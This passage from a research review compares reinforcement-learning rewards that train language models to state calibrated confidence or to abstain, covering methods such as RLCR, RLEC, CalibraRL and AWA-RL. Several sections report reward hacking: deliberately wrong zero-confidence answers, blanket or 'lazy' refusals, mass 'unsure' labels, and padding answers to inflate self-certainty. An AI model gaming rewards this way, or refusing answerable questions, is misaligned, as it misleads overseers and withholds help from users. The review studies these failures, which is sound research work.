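Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game. A model saw up to five draws from a random source with five possible outcomes and had to predict the next one. If it was very unsure, it could answer "−1" with zero confidence. With the Brier version of the reward, it predicted correctly 34% of the time and its confidence was well calibrated. With the logarithmic version, it answered "−1" nearly every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but got no right answers. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version didn't cause this problem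 and was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version, so a reward that gives a model an incentive to avoid answering doesn't always make it do so.

The Brier score can cause the same problem if it has too much weight. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards are safe. Besides the conditions that make honesty optimal, the main requirement is that a right answer reported at zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR only just meets this requirement, because both earn 0. If a developer doubled the squared penalty, the right answer would earn −1 and the wrong one would still earn 0. An honest report would earn $2p^2 - p$ on average, where $p$ is the model's chance of being right. This is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%, so on those questions the model would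 do better to give a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence. The researchers report that models do learn to exploit unsafe rewards on some realistic datasets.

This "flaw" could be useful to someone who wants the model to abstain. In the guessing game, answering "−1" meant abstaining, so the logarithmic reward amounted to a rule to answer only when at least 65% sure. The model could rarely be that sure after five or fewer draws. But nobody chose the 65% threshold, and the reward doesn't distinguish an honest "I don't know" from a false name reported at zero confidence. A developer who wants a threshold should set it explicitly and give abstention its own reward.

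### Training only the confidence

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the logarithmic score with no reward for correctness. A model trained this way on whole responses would have an incentive to give wrong answers with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they used the Brier score alone. Accuracy fell to zero as the model produced empty or trivial answers. *Rewarding Doubt* avoids this by fixing the answer before the rewarded step. The model answers, the system treats that answer as part of the prompt, and PPO then adjusts only how the model produces a confidence from 0 to 10.

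The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 4.6 points, compared with about 1 under the Brier score. At 100% confidence the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, so the researchers clip confidence to keep it slightly away from 0 and 1.

They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on trivia questions from TriviaQA, with an answer key supplying the feedback. These are some of the results on TriviaQA:

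| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.346 | 0.59 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.113 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the model's internal activations | 0.019 | 0.82 |
| PPO-M | 0.326 | 0.53 |
| PPO-C | 0.361 | 0.54 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.86 |

The trained model's stated confidence was almost perfectly calibrated and ranked answers better than any of the alternatives. PPO-M and PPO-C, Leng's two corrections for biased reward models, hardly helped. That may be because they learn from which response a reward model prefers, while *Rewarding Doubt* learns from whether the answer was right.

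On medical exam questions not used in training, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, ECE stayed at about 0.29, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. A model can thus get better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones on a new kind of question, even while its confidence remains far above or below its actual accuracy.

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%, as intended. The trained model gives as many wrong answers as before, but its confidence scores are more useful. It will fabricate less only if something acts on those scores.

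### From a stated confidence to a threshold

A threshold and a stated confidence are more closely related than they look. Suppose a user sets a target $t$, and the system scores $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for withholding the answer. These are the rewards that Kalai and colleagues proposed, multiplied by $1-t$, so answering still pays only when the chance of being right is above $t$. Now let the model state one confidence $q$, and let the system show the answer at every target up to $q$ and withhold it above that. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, prove that adding up the scores over all targets from 0 to 1, and doubling the total, gives exactly RLCR's reward:

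$$2\int_0^q (c - t)\,dt = 2qc - q^2 = c - (q-c)^2$$

The last step works because $c$ is either 0 or 1. Stating 30% confidence therefore amounts to answering users who will accept 30% reliability and abstaining for those who require more. A single model trained on RLCR's reward can serve all of these users, provided another part of the system applies each user's threshold.

Tan and colleagues show that weighting the targets differently produces other safe rewards. With equal weights and Kalai's original penalties, a right answer scores $q$ and a wrong one scores $q + \ln(1-q)$. A wrong answer at 90% confidence then scores −1.40, compared with −0.81 under RLCR. Rewards like this penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, which may suit a developer who would rather have too many abstentions than too many fabrications.

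*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) combines the two steps. It trains a model to state calibrated probabilities and to abstain when its probability is below a threshold the user has set. The model can also flag individual doubtful claims instead of abandoning the whole response. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics was tested on BeyondAIME, a difficult mathematics test. Abstaining when uncertain improved its ratio of right answers to fabrications by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If the scale uses natural logarithms, abstaining multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for the small model and about 1.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 could still solve many more of the problems.

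### Why did thresholds in the prompt fail at first?

Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), which states the target in the prompt and lets the model decide whether to answer. They chose a random target for each training question and scored the response with Kalai's penalty for that target. The trained model fabricated answers at about the same rate whatever the target was. They attributed this to the noise of learning many thresholds at once.

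He and colleagues found a more specific cause in GRPO, the training algorithm. After subtracting the group's average reward, the usual version divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that four of eight responses to a question are wrong and the other four are abstentions:

| Target | Reward for a wrong answer | Wrong / abstain, after subtracting the average | Wrong / abstain, after also dividing by the standard deviation |
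|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −0.5 / +0.5 | −1 / +1 |
| 90% | −9 | −4.5 / +4.5 | −1 / +1 |

The penalty for a wrong answer is nine times as large at the 90% target, but the division removes the difference, so both targets push the model equally hard towards abstaining. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. The target has some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare and became rarer during training. Sampling 16 responses instead of eight didn't fix the problem.

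The new method, RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), drops the division. That restores the signal but leaves very large penalties at high targets, which can make training unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$. Because this is the same positive number for all three, it changes how strongly the question affects the model but not when answering is the better choice. At a 90% target with $b = 1$, the reward is 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one, instead of 1 and −9.

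The value of $b$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first gets a strong signal about the target and later a gentler one. The model failed to distinguish the targets at all when $b$ was fixed at 1. With $b$ fixed at 0, it distinguished them early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. Putting the division back made the targets indistinguishable again, which supports the researchers' explanation of why ERT failed.

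### Does RLEC meet the user's target?

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on equal numbers of mathematics problems and modified HotpotQA questions, then tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target went from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with ordinary RLVR, ERT or TruthRL's fixed reward hardly changed.

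An accuracy of 81% is still well short of a 90% target. If these averages come from the same pool of questions, wrong answers fell from about 26% of all questions to 10%, while right answers fell from 55% to 41%. The model avoided slightly more than one error for each right answer it gave up.

The next table compares RLEC with RLCR, using an external threshold to withhold RLCR's answers. "Shortfall" is the average amount by which accuracy on answered questions missed the target. "Score" averages $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, over targets from 0 to 90%. All figures are averages across the eight benchmarks:

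| Model and training | Accuracy when it must answer | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, RLVR | 47.1% | 0.151 | 0.072 |
| 4B, RLCR | 46.4% | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| 4B, RLEC | 46.6% | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| 30B, RLVR | 52.3% | 0.130 | 0.088 |
| 30B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.092 | 0.146 |
| 30B, RLEC | 52.4% | 0.083 | 0.188 |

Neither method is clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 30B versions had similar error rates when they answered the same share of questions. RLEC's advantage is control, since it responded to changes of one percentage point in the target on competition mathematics, whereas the RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of ten points. RLEC could also abstain more often than RLCR when the target was very high. With only one training run per setting, small differences in the table may be due to chance.

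The results are weakest on beyond-knowledge questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the 30B model got 8.3% right when it had to answer. Its shortfall was 0.368, and it would have been 0.375 if accuracy had stayed at 8.3% at every target, so the targets made the answers it gave barely more reliable. It still scored better than RLVR (−0.13 against −0.31), presumably because it answered fewer questions.

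The relevant test for missing context is the modified HotpotQA, where the 30B model came within 0.01 of the target on average. However, the 4B model got 68% of these questions right when forced to answer, even though the researchers say they removed relevant paragraphs. Damani and colleagues got only 62% from a larger Qwen3 model with both paragraphs present. Perhaps the newer study graded more leniently, or many questions were answerable without the missing paragraphs. In either case, the answer key still contained the original answers, so the result doesn't measure how often the model fabricated an answer that its passages didn't support.

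### What does training add to a good prompt?

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) state the payoffs in the prompt and don't train the model. They ask it for an answer and its confidence, and tell it that a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4. They also give it five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. Every question has a known answer, so this is again a test of beyond-knowledge questions.

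The study measures over-abstention unusually well because the researchers ask a model for its best guess whenever it abstains, which shows whether abstaining prevented an error or lost a right answer. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell from about 52% of questions with a plain prompt to 20% with I-CALM, while its right answers fell from 45% to 36%. Abstention was less selective when the prompt merely invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. GPT-5 mini then withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right, and Llama 3 8B abstained on 99.8% of questions.

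GPT-5 mini abstained less when asked for its confidence. With the full prompt, which asked for a confidence and stated the payoffs, it answered 56% of the questions. Removing the request for confidence lowered this to 25%. Removing the payoffs instead raised it to 76%, and 43% of those answers were wrong, compared with 36% under the full prompt.

A good prompt can therefore prevent many errors in a capable model. But GPT-5 mini didn't treat the payoffs as numbers. The researchers varied them widely, apparently in a version of the prompt without the principles. The threshold column below comes from the decision rule for answering or abstaining:

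| Payoff: right / wrong / abstain | Best threshold for answering | Errors withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Making the penalty for errors a hundred times larger should have stopped the model from answering almost anything, but it had no visible effect. When abstaining earned 40 points, the model should never have answered, yet it still gave two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. Its choices depended more on how attractive abstention sounded than on the expected score.

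RLEC training seems to teach a model to adjust its abstention rate to the target it is given. He and colleagues gave their RLVR and RLEC models the same instruction about targets, and only the RLEC model's abstention rate followed the target. Their models were much smaller than GPT-5 mini presumably is, and nobody has tested I-CALM and RLEC on the same model and questions.

Training also makes the stated confidence more accurate. With I-CALM's prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct had an ECE of 0.45 on PopQA. After *Rewarding Doubt*, the same model's ECE was 0.02 on TriviaQA, the dataset it had trained on, and 0.11 to 0.29 on the two datasets it hadn't trained on. The datasets contain different questions, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the benefit of training. For a small open model, though, a prompt alone leaves the stated confidence too inaccurate to support a threshold such as "answer only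 if you are 75% sure".

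## Can a model's other answers to the same question set the reward for abstaining?

TruthRL gives every abstention a reward of 0, even when the model could easily have answered the question. But GRPO already samples a group of responses to each question, which shows how often the model's attempted answers are correct. If five of six attempted answers are wrong, a response that abstained probably avoided an error, but if five are right, it probably missed a chance to answer correctly. Several methods use the sampled answers to set the reward for abstaining. Most of them check the answers against a key, and some also check whether the answers agree with one another.

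### Preference pairs from sampled answers

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, tried an early version called Reinforcement Learning from Knowledge Feedback (RLKF). They kept the reward model and PPO stages of RLHF but added preference pairs that came from a rule instead of from people. (A different method from 2024 has the same acronym.) For each question, they sampled several answers from the model and built one pair:

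- If every answer was right, the pair preferred a right answer to a refusal.
- If only some were right, it preferred a right answer to a wrong one.
- If none was right, it preferred a refusal to a wrong answer.

The reward model therefore never learns to favour refusing a question that the model answers correctly one time in ten. For questions without an answer key, the rule ranked answering above refusing in a pair if more than half of the sampled answers matched, and refusing above answering if fewer than half did.

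After its initial training on ordinary preference data about helpfulness, the reward model scored a refusal above a wrong answer in only 27% of pairs for GSM8K problems that Llama 2 7B never solved. After training on the new pairs, it did so in 65%. This is fairly direct evidence that a reward model trained on ordinary preferences can score a wrong answer above an abstention. But many of the refusals were stock sentences recommending a calculator, which may have scored badly for reasons other than abstaining.

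Agreement was a noisy substitute for an answer key. Adding only the agreement-based pairs raised the reward model's overall accuracy on GSM8K pairs from 51.6% to 53.4%. Also adding arithmetic pairs that the researchers had checked against correct answers raised it to 67.1%.

The next table shows the shares right, wrong and abstained for Llama 2 7B Chat. The RLHF and RLKF versions trained on the same prompts and differed only in the reward model:

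| Version | Arithmetic | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt, no further training | 24% / 31% / 45% | 10% / 36% / 54% | 42% / 36% / 21% |
| RLHF | 27% / 41% / 32% | 17% / 57% / 26% | 52% / 37% / 12% |
| RLKF | 32% / 12% / 56% | 17% / 40% / 43% | 50% / 18% / 32% |

On TriviaQA, RLKF made half as many errors as RLHF, and its share of right answers was less than two percentage points lower. On GSM8K, where RLKF had no answer key, the improvement was smaller. A simpler method, which samples several answers at the time of use and replies only when they agree, did better there. It got 20% right and 23% wrong but took ten times as much computation, by the researchers' count. RLKF's training evidently captured only part of the information in the samples.

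All three tests consist of questions that have answers, so they measure errors of knowledge and calculation. Xu and colleagues also propose an overall "reliability" score that would be misleading on unanswerable questions. An and Xu (2025) point out in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* that on a test with only unanswerable questions, a model that always abstains scores 0, while one that fabricates half the time scores 0.25.

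### CalibraRL's two rewards

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, use the group of answers that GRPO samples for each question to calculate the reward for abstaining, without a reward model. They had noticed that Llama 3 8B sometimes abstained on questions it usually answered correctly on other attempts. Their method also adjusts the reward for answering, using the average probability of the answer's tokens as a confidence score.

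An answer earns

$$r_{\text{answer}} = 2y - 1 - 0.5\,(c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, and $c$ is the confidence. The first part gives +1 or −1, and the second is a Brier penalty. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −1 − 0.5 × 0.81 = −1.405, while one at 30% confidence scores −1.045. A right answer scores 0.995 at 90% confidence and 0.755 at 30%. Training therefore discourages confident errors a little more than hesitant ones. The model doesn't report $c$, so this term gives it no direct incentive to state its confidence honestly.

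To set the reward for abstaining, CalibraRL estimates $p$, the model's accuracy on this question when it answers. Before seeing any answers, it treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $C$ right and $W$ wrong answers, the updated estimate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + C$ and $1 + W$. If $q$ is the probability under this distribution that $p$ is below 0.5, abstaining earns

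$$r_{\text{abstain}} = 0.5\,(2q - 1)$$

Here are some examples:

| Right / wrong answers in the group | Probability that accuracy is below 50% | Reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 1 / 2 | 0.6875 | +0.19 |
| 1 / 5 | 0.9375 | +0.4375 |
| 10 / 20 | 0.965 | +0.46 |
| 3 / 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 / 1 | 0.0625 | −0.4375 |

The second and fourth rows have the same success rate, but 30 answers are stronger evidence than three, so abstaining earns a higher reward with 30. *TIAR* (2026) uses only the success rate. Its reward for abstaining is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed, so if the only attempt fails, abstaining earns as much as a correct answer.

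With either method, the threshold for answering stays at about 50%, as in TruthRL. If we ignore CalibraRL's confidence penalty, answering and abstaining both earn 0 on average when half the model's attempts at a question succeed. Abstaining earns more than 0 on harder questions and less than 0 on easier ones. The adaptive reward changes how strongly training pushes the model towards the better choice, but it doesn't change which choice is better.

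### Groups in which the adaptive reward has no effect

If all the responses in a group are abstentions, CalibraRL has no right or wrong answers to count. The probability that $p$ is below 0.5 stays at its starting value of 0.5, and every abstention gets a reward of 0. As with any GRPO group whose rewards are identical, the model learns nothing from the group. A different starting estimate wouldn't help, because all the abstentions would still get the same reward.

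This makes over-abstention hard to correct once it becomes frequent. CalibraRL reduces the problem by sampling 32 responses per question. If a model abstains on a question 90% of the time, only about 3% of groups that size are all abstentions, but at 99%, about 72% are. Increasing the group size from 4 to 32 raised the accuracy of the answers Llama gave by 5 to 11 points, depending on the test, though some of that gain may come from the better estimate of $p$ that a larger group gives. Increasing it to 64 helped little more.

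Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions cause a different problem. CalibraRL divides each score by the group's standard deviation, a step that He and colleagues removed in RLEC because it cancels the size of the penalty. *EchoSpec* (2026), a study of search agents, shows that if a group of $G$ responses has $k$ abstentions and the rest are equally penalised wrong answers, each abstention scores $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, whatever the penalty. With two abstentions and six wrong answers, abstentions in CalibraRL would therefore score about 1.73 whether their reward was 0 or nearly +0.5. The adaptive reward has almost no effect in these groups, where the case for abstaining is strongest.

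CalibraRL's reward for abstaining does affect scores in mixed groups. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, a fixed reward of 0 gives each abstention a final score of 0.71, while CalibraRL's reward of 0.4375 raises it to 1.03. These scores leave out the confidence penalty.

Cancelling the penalty can also cause excessive abstention. In *EchoSpec*, the penalty for a wrong answer was only 0.1 points, so answering was worthwhile with as little as a 9% chance of being right. But with the division by the standard deviation, the model was abstaining on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps.

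### Does CalibraRL do better than TruthRL?

Zhang and colleagues tested two models on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Each question came with five passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and an answer key supplied the feedback. These averages over the three tests follow from their published measures:

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
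|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt only | 32.9% | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 39.4% | 35.3% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% |

CalibraRL mostly made Llama more cautious. Compared with TruthRL, it led Llama to give about six fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also about six fewer right ones. The Qwen results are better evidence of an improvement, because Qwen made fewer errors and gave slightly more right answers.

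The researchers then removed each part of the reward in turn. Without the confidence penalty, the share of wrong answers rose by 1.4 percentage points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen. With a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining, it rose by 1.9 and 1.0 points. Either part alone gave most of the improvement over TruthRL. All the runs used one random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance. Still, this comparison, which SALU's developers never made, suggests that a confidence term based on token probabilities has a small effect at best.

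CalibraRL also lowered ECE on every test, by 30.8% overall. That figure covers only answered questions, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. On Natural Questions, the accuracy of Llama's answers rose from 43% to 69%, largely because it abstained on more of the questions it would have got wrong. Those abstentions would narrow the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and accuracy even if its confidence on each question stayed the same. ECE was still 0.35 on HotpotQA after training, so Llama's token probabilities remained a poor guide to its accuracy there.

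A first round of supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples had helped in the experiments by Jha and colleagues, but it made CalibraRL worse. Average accuracy on answered questions fell from 69% to 60% for Llama and from 65% to 62% for Qwen. Both models already abstained on at least a quarter of the questions when the prompt allowed it, so they didn't need examples to make abstention common enough to reward.

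### A remembered answer can penalise a correct abstention

Some of the retrieved passages in these tests presumably lacked the answer, but Zhang and colleagues don't report results for those questions separately. Their results therefore show that the model tends to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but they don't show that it recognises when a passage lacks the answer.

A success rate can even give the wrong signal when information is missing. Suppose the passage doesn't name the 1937 whaling treaty, but the model remembers the name from training. If five of six attempts match the key, abstaining earns −0.4375, and training pushes the model to answer from memory. Answering from memory is fine for a trivia assistant but not for a tool that should report only what a contract says. If the model doesn't remember the name, every attempt fails and abstaining earns close to +0.5. Abstaining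 would earn the same if the passage did contain the name and the model kept misreading it.

Labelling such questions as unanswerable would solve this problem, as it would for RLCR. CalibraRL would then reward abstaining even when the model recalled the real name, as long as it abstained in some of its samples.

### Rewarding agreement among answers

An and Xu's method, FiSCoRe, bases the reward on how many of a model's answers have the same meaning. The model gives ten answers to each question and labels each one "sure" or "unsure". A separate language model groups the answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy. The model earns a point for labeling an answer "sure" if its group has five or more answers, or "unsure" if the group is smaller. An and Xu treat "unsure" as an abstention, so the system has to discard those answers before the user sees them.

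But where semantic entropy gives the whole question one score, FiSCoRe judges each answer separately. When asked for Coca-Cola's juice brand, the trained Llama 3 8B labelled its "maid" answers "sure" and its "simply" and "fanta" answers "unsure". (The key accepts "maid" for Minute Maid.)

The model could exploit this reward by giving ten different wrong answers and labelling them all "unsure". When the researchers rewarded only the labels, the model did this and came to abstain on almost everything. They added a larger reward for answers that match an answer key, so FiSCoRe needs a key even though only the agreement among the model's answers decides which label is right.

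Rewarding agreement is risky for context-unanswerable questions because the model can repeat the same wrong answer. If six of ten answers wrongly give "The Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the treaty's name, FiSCoRe rewards "sure" on all six. The correctness reward doesn't fix this, because a wrong answer doesn't earn it, whichever label it has. This could realistically happen with SQuAD 2.0, whose passages contain plausible wrong answers.

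An and Xu tested FiSCoRe only on answerable questions that the model had to answer from memory. Their main score, out of 100, combines two abilities: continuing to answer questions that the original model got right, and abstaining on those it got wrong. All the versions trained on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and the other three tests were unfamiliar. Each cell gives Llama 3 8B first and Qwen2.5-7B second:

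| Test | R-Tuning | GRPO with semantic entropy | FiSCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 79.0 / 82.7 | 73.9 / 79.0 | 74.3 / 76.6 |
| TriviaQA | 49.5 / 54.4 | 65.0 / 72.0 | 70.8 / 81.1 |
| Natural Questions | 43.5 / 38.7 | 49.5 / 55.3 | 61.3 / 66.8 |
| SciQ | 39.5 / 48.3 | 57.0 / 61.0 | 62.3 / 64.6 |

R-Tuning, the supervised method, did best on ParaRel but abstained far too often elsewhere. Llama trained with R-Tuning answered 26% of TriviaQA questions correctly, down from 68% before training, while Llama trained with FiSCoRe answered 62% correctly. On ParaRel, FiSCoRe raised Llama's share of correct answers from 49% to 59%. The score may also understate this result because it has no category for questions that a model newly learns to answer.

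The study also compares imitation with reinforcement learning on the same training data, using semantic entropy to decide which questions to abstain on. For Llama, imitation scored slightly higher on ParaRel (76.6 against 73.9) but much lower on TriviaQA (47.7 against 65.0). The two versions abstained in different formats, which could explain part of the gap, but the result is consistent with TruthRL's finding that abstention learned by imitation transfers poorly to new kinds of question.

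### When refusing is easier than searching

A search agent, a model that runs several searches before it answers, can skip the searching by refusing immediately. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), a different team from CalibraRL's, call this "lazy refusal" in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining. Setting the abstention reward at just 0.05 made the model abstain on 99.9% of test questions.

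Under that reward, abstaining should have a higher expected reward than answering only when the chance of a right answer is below 5%. The untrained agent may have been right less often than that. Once nearly all its samples were abstentions, there would have been little difference in reward between them for GRPO to use.

Their method, Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), first estimates how often a version trained without abstention answers each question correctly. Its starting reward for abstaining is

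$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where $p$ is that success rate, with a minimum of 5%, and $\gamma$ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. For a question with a 30% success rate, abstaining earns 0.70 if $\gamma$ is 1 but only 0.21 if $\gamma$ is 0.2. Answering earns 0.30 on average, so the lower value of $\gamma$ makes an attempt worthwhile. The threshold for answering falls from 50% to about 25%.

A second adjustment compares the model's abstention rate in each training batch with the rate these estimates imply. Suppose the expected rate is 20% and $\gamma$ is 0.2. If the model abstains 60% of the time, the reward for abstaining on the question above drops from 0.21 to −0.39, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. If the model abstains only 10% of the time, the reward rises to 0.61 instead.

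The researchers also tried starting with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. This prevented the collapse under fixed rewards and gave the best results. The table averages three tests that require combining facts from several sources:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
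| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

With $\gamma$ at 0.2, AWA-RL avoided nearly 16 errors per hundred questions but lost about two right answers. A fixed reward of 0.2 gave almost the same error rate but four fewer right answers per hundred. AWA-RL's advantage over a fixed reward was smaller at higher abstention rates.

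Adding unanswerable questions to the training data worked in the SUM study, but its effect was much less predictable here. With 30% unanswerable questions, the agent that started without the supervised stage abstained on 52% of the test questions, while the one that started with it abstained on 2%.

AWA-RL needs an answer key, which a language model uses to judge the agent's answers. Every test question has an answer in that key. The researchers also removed training questions on which every attempt failed. This probably removed many of the questions whose answers the agent couldn't find in Wikipedia, leaving it far fewer chances to learn to recognize missing evidence.

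The paper does show one case in which the agent recognized that it lacked information. The question was how many miles of highway a particular city has, and the agent took the city to be Nanjing. It found the density of the highways but not their total length. In its reasoning, it considered a figure of about 210 miles, then rejected it and replied that there was not enough information, explaining which figure was missing. One selected example can't show how often this happens. Researchers could measure that by removing the page containing the answer from the search collection and comparing the agent's replies with and without it.

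## How does confidence-guided training go wrong?

Training on confidence works only while confidence is related to correctness, and the training can weaken that relation. The clearest demonstrations of this use mathematics and science problems that all have answers. In training aimed at abstention, researchers have directly observed that GRPO can cancel the penalty for a wrong answer, that models abstain too often, and that abstention often transfers badly to other kinds of question. Researchers observed the other failures, such as the collapse of rewards based on a model's own confidence, on reasoning tasks, so their effect on unanswerable questions is inferred.

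### Rewarding confidence without checking the answer

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models with their own confidence as the only reward. Their method, Intuitor, needs no answer key and no human ratings. It uses "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from treating every token in its vocabulary as equally likely:

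$$-\frac{1}{m|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\big(|V|\,p_i(j)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the response, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $p_i(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. If the vocabulary had four tokens, equal probabilities would score 0, a split of 70/10/10/10 would score 0.43, and a split of 97/1/1/1 would score 2.08. GRPO then makes responses with above-average self-certainty more common.

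The reward formula doesn't depend on whether the response is true or whether a passage supports it. A fluent fabrication can therefore score as high as a correct answer. A stock refusal can too, because the model is nearly certain of each token after the first. The researchers expected the reward to work because models tend to be less confident on difficult or unfamiliar problems, so confidence carries some information about correctness.

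Ten steps of Intuitor training on mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 67.3% to 81.1%, compared with 75.8% for GRPO with an answer key. By the end of training, Intuitor's accuracy had fallen to 79.2%, while GRPO's had risen to 82.6%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, used the same reward and training problems and found a much steeper decline. These are their accuracies on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

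| Model | Start | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

The instruction-tuned model, the kind people use as an assistant, only got worse. The mathematics model kept improving, perhaps because its most probable answers were more often right.

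Most of the base model's early gain came from formatting. At the start, 31 of its right answers were in the wrong format and earned no credit. After 20 steps only one was, and the total number of right answers had hardly changed (291 before, 289 after). After 40 steps it had fallen to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.)

Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. They tracked 14 words that tend to appear where reasoning changes direction, including "wait", "check", "perhaps" and "maybe". The frequency of these words in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell by more than a third over 80 training steps. In one example, a version of this model trained with a closely related reward had to add 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x. It wrote −5x instead of −13x and finished without checking. Before this training, the model found the right answer to the same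 problem but kept rechecking it until it reached the length limit.

Several of those words are hedges, which helped detect SelfAware's unanswerable questions in Tomani's experiments. A self-certainty reward might therefore remove a useful warning sign, though nobody has tested this on unanswerable questions.

Zhao and colleagues disagree that the reward is inherently unstable. In their experiments, self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better after Intuitor than after GRPO. But when they scored answers with a frozen copy of the original model, around step 100 the model being trained began adding an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answers. This raised the average confidence, and accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current version of the model prevented the collapse. Zhang and colleagues apparently scored with the current version too, and it isn't clear why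 their model declined so much faster.

### Rewarding agreement

Training can also reward a model for agreement among its own answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, sampled 32 answers to each mathematics problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They treated the most common answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every response that matched it. At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the original on competition problems. With two of the three training sets, it roughly matched a model trained on the real answers.

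With the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Repeating one answer wins every vote, which maximizes the reward.

When this training goes wrong, a model can still reason correctly but give the wrong final answer. In examples from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. It then gave 0 as the final answer to both questions and earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority-vote rewards in three Qwen models, so the problem isn't limited to one training run.

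The repeated answer could equally be "I don't know". Similarly, when An and Xu rewarded FiSCoRe's model only for its labels, it came to label nearly everything "unsure".

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could identify with real answers to just 1% of the problems.
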